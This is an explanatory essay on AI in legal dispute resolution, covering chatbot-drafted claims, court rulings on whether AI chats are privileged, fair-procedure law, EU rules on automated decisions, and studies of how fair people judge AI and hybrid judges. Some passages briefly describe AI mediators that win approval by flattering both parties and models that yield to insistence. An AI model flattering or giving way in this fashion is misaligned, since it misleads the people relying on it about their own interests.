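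Sellers reports the case of Tamires Camal Taquidir, a human resources consultant in England whose client, a hospitality company, had not paid her. In June 2026 she won about £7,000 after a three-hour trial at Wandsworth County Court in London. The company had filed a counterclaim and hired both a solicitor and a barrister. Taquidir's legal bill was about £400.

Taquidir used Garfield AI, a law firm licensed in England and Wales, rather than a consumer chatbot. The firm used software to draft all the documents, including the claim form and the witness statements, and hired a human advocate for the trial. One win also shows little about how often such claims succeed. Taquidir may have had a strong case that any competent help would have won, and the press is less likely to report an AI-drafted claim that fails.

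Garfield charges as little as £2 for a letter demanding payment and £50 to file a claim, and these prices may matter more than the victory. A company that owes a freelancer £1,000 can often wait, knowing that a lawyer would cost more than the debt. If the freelancer can sue cheaply, the company has a reason to make a serious offer. Cheap AI help could therefore lead to more settlements as well as more claims, although the Wandsworth dispute went to trial.

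### When a court can read the chats

In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that neither protected a defendant's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

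The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents with a search warrant later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that he had included information they had given him, had written the reports in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them.

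In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs and Claude's outputs, train models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff thought it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but held that he had not sought it from Claude in the sense the privilege requires. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

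Rakoff also refused work product protection because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

On 10 February, the day Rakoff first announced his decision in court, Michigan magistrate judge Anthony Patti reached the opposite result in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). The plaintiff had no lawyer, and the companies she was suing demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti refused their demand, holding that the work product doctrine would protect the material in any event. A person loses that protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one. Patti did not think typing it into ChatGPT counted as such a disclosure, because AI programs "are tools, not persons".

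*Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a review by the law firm Baker Donelson, counts at least eight American opinions on such questions in about four months. Several of the later civil decisions declined to follow Rakoff. The review attributes the split mainly to whether the person using AI is also conducting the case. A rule that required a lawyer to direct the work would leave self-represented parties with no protection. None of the eight came from an appeal court, and none binds other courts.

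Even when a party's chats are protected, a court can require the party to name the AI tool and can limit what is uploaded to it. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case, the court ordered a self-represented plaintiff to name any AI platform to which he had uploaded confidential information. It also allowed the parties to put such information only into tools whose providers had agreed by contract not to train on it or disclose it, and to delete it on request. People who cannot afford more expensive tools often have the most to gain from a chatbot's help, but the court recognized that this restriction excludes most free or cheap tools and may disadvantage these users.

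### Why Heppner settles little about mediation

Rakoff decided whether prosecutors could read documents they already held. He did not consider mediation confidentiality, which usually comes from a statute or an agreement between the parties and protects what people say in the mediation, whether or not they have a lawyer. His case also differs because prosecutors got the documents with a search warrant. The laptop seller would have to ask for the buyer's chats in a lawsuit and show that they were relevant and worth the trouble. Patti thought the request before him failed that test as well.

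Mediation also raises the question, absent from Heppner's case, of whether a party who consults a chatbot breaches a duty of confidentiality to the other side. A buyer who pastes the seller's confidential offer into a chatbot has given it to an outside company, even if the seller never obtains the chat. Prince, in *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice*, warns that a party who enters settlement terms into a generative AI tool may breach confidentiality. Whether this is a breach depends on the wording of the agreement. A party could invoke Patti's distinction between tools and persons if the agreement forbids disclosure "to any person", but not if it forbids sharing the terms with any outside service.

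Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy is the most relevant part of the ruling here, since a mediator could make the same point about where the information goes. But his reading applies only to services with similar terms. A paid tool whose provider promises not to train on or disclose what users type would need a separate analysis, as would a model running on the user's own computer.

The law also varies by place. Haddad argues in *Can AI Replace a Divorce Mediator in California?* that California's strong statutory protection for mediation does not extend to what spouses tell a consumer chatbot. Haddad sells mediation services, and acknowledges that Heppner was not a family case. A spouse could respond that the California statute also covers writings prepared for the purpose of a mediation, which might include notes made with an AI tool. Mondaq's *US courts find privilege applies to use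 of public AI tools* points out that the American decisions are not directly relevant in England, where courts apply their own rules on privilege.

People who want help in the meantime can reduce the risk by asking general questions before the session and leaving out names, offers and anything the other side disclosed in confidence. For example, a buyer who asks "What can a buyer claim if a laptop is older than advertised?" can get most of the useful legal information without revealing anything about the talks. To counter the chatbot's flattery, the buyer can also ask for the seller's best case, as a careful user of the Resolution Simulator would.

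## What a fair procedure requires

A fair procedure lets the seller present their actual case, rather than having a chatbot guess at it, and lets the buyer answer. Psychologists and lawyers have both worked out what else it needs. Psychologists study what leads people to accept a result, while the law sets out what a court must do before imposing one, so people can feel well treated by a procedure that a court would reject.

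### Control over the process and over the result

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished process control, which is power over what the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is power over the result. In arbitration, the laptop buyer can choose which evidence and arguments to present but not the outcome. In mediation, either party can refuse the terms, so both keep decision control.

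*A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) discusses Thibaut and Walker's view that the best procedure depends on the type of conflict. They thought that when the parties disagree about a fact, such as the year a laptop was made, a neutral person should both investigate and decide, because each party has a reason to distort the evidence. When the parties disagree about how to share something, the neutral person should still decide, but the parties should control how their cases are presented, because they know best what each has contributed.

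Under this theory, fixed questions do little harm in a dispute about the laptop's age, because the serial number can settle it. They could do much more harm to Dana, the separating spouse in the earlier example, if she gave up a career so that Sam could take a job abroad. If the form has no field for that, she loses control over a point that a fair division depends on.

Actual litigants may want less control than expected. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* surveyed 413 people in California, Oregon and Utah shortly after their civil cases began. They preferred procedures that gave a third party control, especially one in which a lawyer spoke for them. They least liked speaking freely with the other side. An AI mediator that puts both parties in one chat has the feature they liked least. One that carries messages between the parties might suit them better, although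 preferences may change once people have tried a procedure.

### Why people accept a loss

A widely used list of four elements of fair procedure comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on why people obey the law. Voice means that each party can give an account before anyone decides. Neutrality means that the decision-maker openly applies the same rules to both sides. Respect covers courtesy and attention to people's rights. Trustworthy motives means that the decision-maker sincerely tries to do right by both parties.

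Losing parties value these elements partly because they can rarely check whether the result was correct. The buyer may not know the law on misleading listings, but can see whether the magistrate read the messages and asked which model arrived. People also care whether an institution takes them seriously, apart from the money. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people obey the law partly because they consider it fair, so the effects of a procedure can reach beyond one case.

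People may feel heard, though, even when their views had no influence on the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some participants could give their views only after the experimenter had made the decision. They still rated the procedure as fairer than did participants who had no chance to speak, though less fair than did those who spoke beforehand. Software could easily produce this effect by thanking a buyer for every message while never changing the proposed refund.

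Software also has no motives for the buyer to trust, so that part of Tyler's list has to apply to the court or company running the software. A company that earns a fee for each settlement has a reason to hurry the buyer.

### What the law guarantees

European and American law share five basic requirements, though how much of each a case needs depends on what is at stake. The seller must have notice of the claim in time to respond, and a chance to answer the buyer's evidence. The decision-maker must be impartial and give reasons. There must be a way to have a wrong decision reviewed.

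Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because an appeal court had ordered a tenant's eviction without addressing his argument that the landlord's claim was out of time. That argument could have decided the case, so it needed a specific answer. Article 6 does not guarantee an appeal in civil cases, but if a body that is not a proper tribunal decides first, a court must be able to examine the case fully.

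*Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997) may matter for AI summaries. A lower court had sent the Swiss Federal Court its comments on a case, and nobody showed them to the parties. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation regardless of whether the comments had affected the judgment. A party could cite this ruling to demand any AI analysis that reaches the judge. The court might reply that the analysis resembles a clerk's internal memo, which parties normally never see. That comparison is weaker if an outside company supplies the software and nobody on the court's staff has checked its output.

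The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. To decide how much process a person is due, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely benefit of an extra safeguard, and the cost to the government. Suppose that showing the parties the magistrate's AI summary costs $2 a case and prevents a $400 error in one case out of 50. The safeguard then prevents an average of $8 of error per case, so it is easy to justify even for small claims.

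In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal case that Chen and colleagues cite, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score that software had calculated with a secret formula when sentencing a defendant, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. That condition would be hard to apply to a draft judgment that the judge signs unchanged.

### How far these rights reach private procedures

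The Convention binds states, and people can give up some Article 6 rights by freely and unequivocally agreeing to arbitration. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein did not agree freely, because she had to accept sports arbitration to compete professionally. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the Strasbourg court held that the arbitration therefore had to meet Article 6 standards, and that refusing her a public hearing had violated them. A laptop buyer who clicked through a shop's terms could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker if other shops sold the same laptop without an arbitration clause.

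In the United States, due process constrains the government, and courts have generally held that it does not apply to private arbitration. A losing party has to rely mainly on the Federal Arbitration Act, which lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrator was evidently partial or refused to hear material evidence. Relying on a summary that left out a crucial photograph might count as refusing to hear evidence, but a court would probably want proof of more than an oversight.

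Mediation needs fewer guarantees because the parties can refuse it, and they get most of their protection from contract law and professional codes. Compulsory mediation needs more. In *Alassini* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice let Italy require telecom customers to attempt a settlement before suing, provided that, among other conditions, the outcome was not binding, the procedure caused no substantial delay and customers could take part other than electronically. If an EU country made AI mediation compulsory with no offline alternative, the scheme would probably fail the last condition.

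### European rules on automated decisions

Three European laws deal directly with automation: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) on alternative dispute resolution (ADR) for consumers, and the AI Act.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions about a person, with legal or similarly significant effects | A ban with exceptions, and safeguards where an exception applies | 25 May 2018 |
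| Consumer ADR Directive | Automated means in an ADR body's decision-making | Advance notice, and human review on request | 20 September 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(a) | Systems intended to help courts, or ADR bodies in a similar way, with facts and law | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organization may use a solely automated decision if it needs one for a contract with the person, if the law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

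Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and adding a human signature may not be enough to avoid it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on the score. The same reasoning might cover a draft award that arbitrators nearly always sign. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a construction company could not rely on it.

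The ADR Directive is wider in one respect, as it applies even if a person also takes part in the decision. The dispute body must tell the parties in advance that it uses automated means, and must tell them they can ask for human review. The reviewer must come from that body and have the necessary expertise, independence and impartiality. Decision-making includes refusing to take a case as well as deciding it, but excludes purely administrative or technical tasks.

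These rights cover disputes between consumers and traders, so neither Dana nor the roofer could use them. The Directive also does not specify how thorough the review must be. A reviewer who approves the result after reading only the software's summary would be human-washing, which means using a superficial human check to make an automated decision look legitimate. Member states must write the Directive into national law by 20 March 2028, and they could prevent human-washing by requiring the reviewer to read the original evidence.

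### The AI Act's high-risk entry

Annex III covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers AI intended "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, limits this second category to procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. *Clashing Frameworks* (2025) describes the rule in the same way.

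An arbitration award plainly has such effects. A settlement proposal has none until both parties sign it and it becomes a contract. It is unsettled whether that contract counts as the outcome of the procedure or whether its effects come from the parties' consent instead. The answer will determine whether most AI mediators fall under the rules.

Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A system is not exempt if it profiles people, for instance by using personal data to predict whether Sam will pay maintenance. The supplier itself makes the initial assessment of whether its system is exempt. It must document that assessment and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see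 the assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that drafts small claims decisions as high-risk, with no exemption. They do not treat court chatbots that explain deadlines, or tools intended for the parties or their lawyers, as high-risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system that builds a timeline from the evidence falls outside the high-risk category, but one that summarizes a hearing transcript and selects the key arguments may fall within it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

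On this reading, the AI Arbitrator would be high-risk if the American Arbitration Association offered it in the EU, while the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to advise one party, probably would not. The classification depends on how close the software is to the decision-maker, not on how much harm it can do. A court chatbot that gives the wrong deadline is still not classed as high-risk, even though the error may make someone lose their whole claim.

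These rules were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Systems already in use on the new date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private platform that launches in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Whether it does will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model, which suppliers do often, counts as a significant change.

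### How each job can go wrong

Software that informs the parties can leave out a defense. Suppose the seller replies that the buyer already accepted $150 in full settlement, but the AI summary mentions only the argument over the listing. The buyer then prepares to argue about the listing, not the settlement. If the magistrate relies on the same summary, the judgment may also ignore the defense, as happened in *Ruiz Torija*. Under the Commission's draft, the magistrate's version of the tool might be classed as high-risk, but the buyer's version would not be, even if both omit the same defense.

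When software mediates a dispute, the danger is a private message that the other side cannot answer. For example, a seller might tell an AI mediator in a private session that the buyer often makes false complaints. This is not automatically unfair in mediation, where private sessions are normal and the buyer can refuse any deal. It becomes unfair if the talks fail and the same system drafts the decision, because the evidence then includes an accusation the buyer has had no chance to answer. A mediator must keep the message secret, but a decision-maker must disclose it or ignore it. Software can't do both jobs safely unless the operator starts the decision stage with a new file containing only what both sides have seen.

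Software that suggests terms may be partial without favoring anyone by name. For example, a marketplace that earns commission from sellers might adjust its tool to keep them on the site, so that it proposes $150 for a buyer when a court would usually award $400. A judge would not be allowed to depend on one party for income in this way, but Article 6 does not protect the buyer from a proposal they are free to reject. The practical safeguard is to disclose who pays for the tool and what result its developers trained it to achieve. Comparing its proposals with court decisions would show whether the disclosure was complete.

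The reasons given in an AI-drafted decision can fail to show what determined the result. For example, a draft might refuse a buyer a refund on the ground that the listing was accurate. If a tester deletes only a note about the buyer's four earlier complaints and the new draft grants the refund, then the complaints affected the result even though the reasons never mentioned them. The buyer would spend any review arguing about the listing. Council of Europe guidance on generative AI treats traceable and explainable reasoning as vital for courts.

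Human judges may also write reasons that leave out what influenced them, and the law usually requires only that the stated reasons justify the result. An arbitrator who has read the file and independently agrees with the draft's reasons can meet that standard. If the arbitrator has only checked that the draft reads well, nobody has decided that its reasons are sufficient. One advantage of software is that a tester can remove a fact and run the case again, which is impossible with a judge.

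### Can a machine give someone a hearing?

Even a perfect set of reasons would not satisfy people who think that a hearing requires understanding. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication as a process in which the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Presenting them has a point only if the decision-maker can respond to reasons. If software cannot, a party who addresses it is not getting a hearing, even when the result is correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that automated adjudication would then be "an oxymoron".

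Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, based a similar argument on respect. Legal procedures treat people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". The buyer can provide data about a laptop, but may also have a different idea of what the rule means and how it should apply.

Defenders of AI judges reply that they should be compared with real courts. The British barrister David Pannick wondered whether a computer program could make criminal sentences more consistent and exclude irrelevant factors. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued that AI judges need only be "at least as fair as human judges". Access also matters, because if a hearing costs more than the laptop, the buyer's real choice may be between software and no decision.

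Estonia's justice ministry denied in February 2022 that it had a project to build an AI system for deciding claims under €7,000. Chen and colleagues, citing press coverage from 2019, reported that Estonia was building one, and the country often appears in this debate as a place that already uses AI to decide cases. Given the denial, the example shows little about whether the idea works.

Researchers can test whether software responds to arguments, even if it may be impossible to settle whether it understands them. Chun and Elkins's models usually changed their decision when the decisive fact changed, which is some evidence that they respond to reasons. But the small models that Rabbani and colleagues tested also gave way to insistence without reasons. A model that responds to both reasons and insistence meets only half of Fuller's requirement.

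Consistency is a weaker reply than it looks, since a system that misreads a returns clause can do so in every case. The access argument is much stronger, but it only justifies offering software to people who would otherwise get nothing, not taking human hearings away from people who can have them now. Better models don't fully answer Waldron's argument either. A magistrate who ignores the buyer's photograph is responsible for doing so and may have to explain why. Software can generate an apology, but whoever chose to rely on the software remains responsible.

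The approach Xu described for Singapore, an automated first decision with a judge's hearing on request, largely addresses both sides' concerns. People who are satisfied with the automated decision get a quick answer, and anyone who wants a person to listen can have a hearing. This works only if the hearing is easy to get. If it costs another $100 and takes three months, many buyers with a $400 claim will accept a decision they believe is wrong.

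## Whether people feel fairly treated

A buyer who accepts an automated decision because a hearing costs too much may still feel cheated, and the court won't know unless it asks. Researchers measure perceived fairness with questionnaires. People might rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the procedure was fair, then say whether the decision-maker considered all the facts or understood the losing side. Sela (2018), in *Can Computers Be Fair?*, proposed such a questionnaire for ODR, covering mediation and arbitration run by software as well as by people.

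Much of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are short accounts of somebody else's case. Readers know only what the researcher wrote, so if they are told that the judge is highly accurate, they have little reason to doubt it. A buyer in a real dispute can see that the decision never mentions the photograph they submitted. Vignette readers also have no money at stake and have not waited two months for an answer.

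When people are asked about their own case, winners tend to view the procedure more favorably than losers do, so a useful survey has to compare people who lost under one procedure with people who lost under another. Onlookers' opinions are a poor substitute for those of the people whose cases the software handled, but they still matter because most of the voters who decide whether courts may use AI are onlookers, as is a company choosing whether to agree to an AI arbitrator.

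### A smudged camera, a bail request and a bank robbery

In 2022, Chen and colleagues published two experiments measuring the human-AI fairness gap, the difference between how fair people rate the same procedure when a human runs it and when a machine does. In September 2020, 1,710 people in the United States each read one story in which a man was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera that he believed had a smudge on the lens, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank robbery.

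The stories randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. Both the human and the algorithm were described as highly competent. When the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

People rated the procedure 0.466 points lower when the algorithm decided. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points, and reasoning that was easy to understand raised them by 0.305. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.578 points. The table gives average ratings from that larger experiment, calculated from its published regression results.

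| Decision-maker | No hearing | Hearing | Hard to follow | Easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

A hearing raised perceived fairness by similar amounts for the human judge and the algorithm, so holding one in both courts leaves the gap between them about the same. The gap narrows only if the algorithm offers something that the human judge does not. Even then, an algorithm with a hearing scored lower (4.30) than a human judge without one (4.59). If the benefits of a hearing and easy-to-follow reasoning simply add up, an algorithm with both would score about 4.4, roughly the same as a human judge with neither.

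Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It is realistic for small claims because the human alternative is often a decision on documents alone, as in most of the American Arbitration Association's smaller consumer cases. A laptop buyer might reasonably prefer software that asks questions over an arbitrator who decides without asking any.

The effects are modest. In the larger experiment, the type of decision-maker and the hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation in people's ratings. In the first experiment, the subject of the story mattered more. A human arbitrator in the camera case averaged 3.59, while an algorithm deciding bail averaged 4.22. Readers may have disliked the shop's terms, which forced John into arbitration, or thought he deserved his money back. Whatever the reason, a consumer platform that replaced its software with people could still get poor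 ratings.

The researchers also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the gap in the bail story. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt able to put his case for only 2%. These shares depend on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured attitude affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The 2% figure also comes from readers guessing how a fictional man felt. Someone who has typed a painful story into a chat window might care much more about being able to put their case.

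If accuracy is the main concern, courts could narrow the gap by publishing good error rates. They should be more careful about relying on the finding about easy-to-follow reasoning. In the stories, that reasoning came from a flowchart that let anyone work out how a different fact would have changed the outcome. A language model can write clear reasons that don't let anyone do this. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, so participants today might imagine a very different machine when they read "algorithm".

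### When a human has the last word

Courts rarely propose to let software decide alone, so *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added a hybrid procedure in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm or this combination.

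The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap. Hermstrüwer (2026) explained in a Hong Kong talk that the stories also varied how carefully the judge worked, and that even a brief review was enough to close it. For an operator, this means that a judge who does little more than sign the decision may earn as much public approval as one who spends an hour on the file.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar pattern in an online experiment with 264 people. Participants rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, both in their procedure and in how they treated people, but saw hybrid decisions much as they saw human ones. The study is good evidence of a gap between AI and human judges, but weaker evidence that hybrids close it. An equal split among three groups would put 88 people in each, and a study with groups that small would miss a gap as large as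 the one in the 2021 bail experiment about four times in ten.

Earlier work suggested that people do care how involved the human is in a decision. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) used stories about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. According to Langenbach's *How Does the Computerization of Decision Making Affect Perceptions of Fairness?*, people rated decisions as fairest when humans worked with an algorithm and stayed highly involved. Those stories were about government agencies, while the later ones were about judges and arbitrators. Participants may trust a judge to take a decision seriously even when the review is short, but not trust an official to do the same.

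### Whose ratings?

The hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. An average can easily hide this kind of difference. If nine in ten people rate a hybrid court at 5 and the tenth rates it at 3, the average is still 4.8.

Langenbach (2025), presenting an earlier version of the study with more than 4,800 observations, reported that the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Both findings could be explained if people who have less faith in human judges see less difference between a judge and a machine, and gain less comfort from a judge who checks the machine. If so, changing how courts behave would do more to remedy their distrust than changing the software.

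Groups also differ in what they consider fair. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared reactions to systems that treat groups equally, favor marginalized groups or discriminate against them. People of all political views approved of equal treatment and condemned discrimination. Liberals and racial minorities rated systems that favor marginalized groups as highly as equal ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. A debt platform that gave borrowers from a disadvantaged group more time to pay could therefore get good or bad ratings depending on who answered the survey.

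### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 article that because people are indifferent to how thorough the review is, a court could win their approval with a superficial check, a form of human-washing.

Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 small claims wrong. In one court, reviewers spend an hour on each file and correct 70 of the mistakes, leaving 30 wrong decisions. In another, reviewers spend two minutes on each file and correct five, leaving 95. If the public rates both courts as equally fair, a court that measures its performance by those ratings has no reason to pay for the extra 970 or so hours of review.

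Disclosure alone may not prevent this. Participants in these experiments were told how thorough the review was, and most were still satisfied with a brief one. Parties in real cases usually know less, as eBay's automatic appeals showed.

People may have a sensible reason to value even a short review, since the judge who signs remains responsible for the decision. Participants may have been rating accountability, which a brief review partly preserves. But an appeal or complaint takes time and money, so accountability afterwards does little to help the 95 people with wrong decisions over $400.

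Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the research on criminal justice and found that AI tools change judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions little or not at all. This is some reassurance against the fear that judges will rubber-stamp what software produces. It is probably less relevant to drafted awards, because a draft supplies the result and the reasons ready to sign, whereas a risk score gives a judge one more fact to consider.

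The planted-mistake test suggested earlier for the AI Arbitrator has a parallel in education. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and labeled the score as coming from a person or from AI. In arbitration, the public would learn far more from the share of planted mistakes that reviewers corrected than from a fairness rating.

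High ratings can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. A tenant who doesn't know she is owed her whole deposit may receive half and still rate the procedure highly. An AI mediator could also earn good ratings by flattering both sides. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering replies, even though those replies made them less willing to repair a relationship.

Low ratings don't prove that a procedure is unfair either. Participants rated the algorithm lower in 2020 and 2021 even though the stories described it as highly accurate. A court that replaced accurate software with a less accurate judge might please the public while deciding more cases wrongly. Ratings are most useful alongside an independent check of the case files, because a procedure that does badly on only one of these measures needs different fixes from one that does badly on both.

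### A mediation experiment in South Korea

*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026) describes a web-based experiment on AI in court-annexed mediation, which a court arranges for people whose cases it would otherwise decide. The experiment had 1,000 participants in South Korea and examined a chatbot that ran the mediation and an AI that drafted the settlement proposal.

Participants were very skeptical of AI mediation at first, but considerably less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal. They also judged AI-drafted plans to be significantly fairer and more accurate than human-drafted ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the adjudication experiments.

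This did not clearly produce more settlements. According to an earlier abstract of the study, *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), neither the chatbot nor the AI-drafted plan significantly changed people's willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the mediation. In a later account, Park adds that the AI plan affected acceptance and satisfaction only through how fair and accurate people thought it was. Someone may well think a proposal is fair and still hold out for more money.

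If both plans had the same terms, participants preferred the AI draft because of its label. If a model wrote one plan and a person wrote the other, the model may have drafted a better plan. It is unclear from Park's summaries which explanation is correct. Either would interest a court, but only the second would justify changing who does the drafting.

Explanations had mixed effects. A global explanation gives the general rule, for example that the system proposes a partial refund when a laptop works but does not match its listing. A local explanation gives a reason specific to the case, for example that this laptop is three years older than advertised. Global explanations increased acceptance only when a chatbot ran the mediation. Local explanations backfired when a human had written the proposal.

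Perhaps specific reasons from a human sounded like taking sides, or gave people more to argue with. Redesigning a court's forms on this evidence would be risky, because splitting 1,000 people by mediator, drafter and type of explanation leaves fairly small groups, and an effect that appears in one combination can easily be due to chance.

### Why mediation might differ from adjudication

The most obvious difference is decision control, since the parties to a mediation can refuse the terms. Park stresses that they should keep that power.

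A settlement proposal is also easier to judge on its contents. The buyer can read that the seller will pay $300 and decide whether that is enough. With a binding judgment, the buyer has to trust that the decision-maker got the facts and law right. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness explained more than half of the gap in the bail story. Software may have an advantage in making proposals, because the parties have less reason to suspect it of favoring the other side.

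Other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast just as well. Park's participants used the system, while those in the adjudication experiments read about one. Park's participants also lived in a different country and took part several years after the 2020 and 2021 studies. A direct test would put people through the same dispute with the same software and tell half of them that its figure was binding. If that half rated the process as less fair, their lack of a veto over the result would be the likely cause.

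People may also accept AI for some parts of a mediation and reject it for others. *Using AI in my disputes* found that people were more accepting of AI for preparation than during a session. Their acceptance also depended on how well they expected the AI to perform and whether they trusted the mediator to use it responsibly. A mediator who discloses an AI summary before the session might therefore meet less resistance than one who uses a chatbot in front of the parties.

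### What real users did, and what nobody asked them

Real disputes provide some evidence, but much of it measures behavior instead of opinion. Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam (2025), in *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India*, tested a chatbot on 11,694 traffic cases. The cases came from a Lok Adalat, an Indian forum that settles disputes by conciliation. Everyone received a text message with a link to an online platform, which offered one of five kinds of help at random:

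- a human agent on WhatsApp
- a chatbot
- a recorded phone menu
- a phone menu followed by a human agent
- a chatbot followed by a human agent

The researchers tracked time, clicks and pages viewed. People offered only the chatbot opened about 0.11 more pages in total than those offered only a human agent, and those offered the chatbot and then an agent opened 0.15 more. Clicks and other actions did not differ significantly. Chandra and colleagues conclude that users were better able to voice their views.

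An increase of a tenth of a page view is weak evidence for that. Someone may open another page because the answer was useful or because it made no sense. The phone menu followed by an agent also raised page views, by 0.15, so the increase was not unique to chatbots. The experiment shows that researchers can randomly assign AI help in thousands of real cases, but a question about fairness at the end would have made it far more informative about whether people felt fairly treated.

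*Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (Huang, Liu and Tang, 2024) registered a trial covering 5,000 mediations over unpaid loans in China. In half of the cases, the mediator would receive an AI estimate of the chance of settlement. The planned outcomes were time spent, number of sessions, settlement rate and debt collected. These cover most of what a lender wants to know, but they don't measure whether borrowers felt that a mediator had given up on them after seeing a low estimate.

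The reported result from Adieu's 37 users was about distress rather than fairness.

The American Arbitration Association and the legal research company Jus Mundi surveyed arbitration professionals, not parties. The Association's release, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), reported that professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. The Association sells an AI arbitrator and benefits from that message. The title implies that experience increases trust, but the comparison can't establish this because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Tracking the same arbitrators before and after they adopted AI would be a fairer test, but it would still reveal little about how parties feel when they receive an award.

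Platforms that survey their users can get misleading results because some users never reply. Suppose 1,000 people finish an online case, 200 answer the survey, and 160 of them call the procedure fair. The platform can advertise 80%, but if only 40% of the 800 who didn't answer would have agreed, the true figure is 48%. People who gave up halfway or lost by default are especially likely to be missing from the survey, and they may have the most to complain about.

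### Separating couples and other gaps

The most serious omission in the experiments is family cases. The adjudication scenarios from 2020 to 2026 covered consumer or other arbitration, bail and sentencing. Bail decisions are serious too, but separated parents may have to keep negotiating with each other for years after a decision, over matters such as school holidays. The size of the fairness gap and the reassuring effect of a human signature may not carry over to a dispute over where a child will live.

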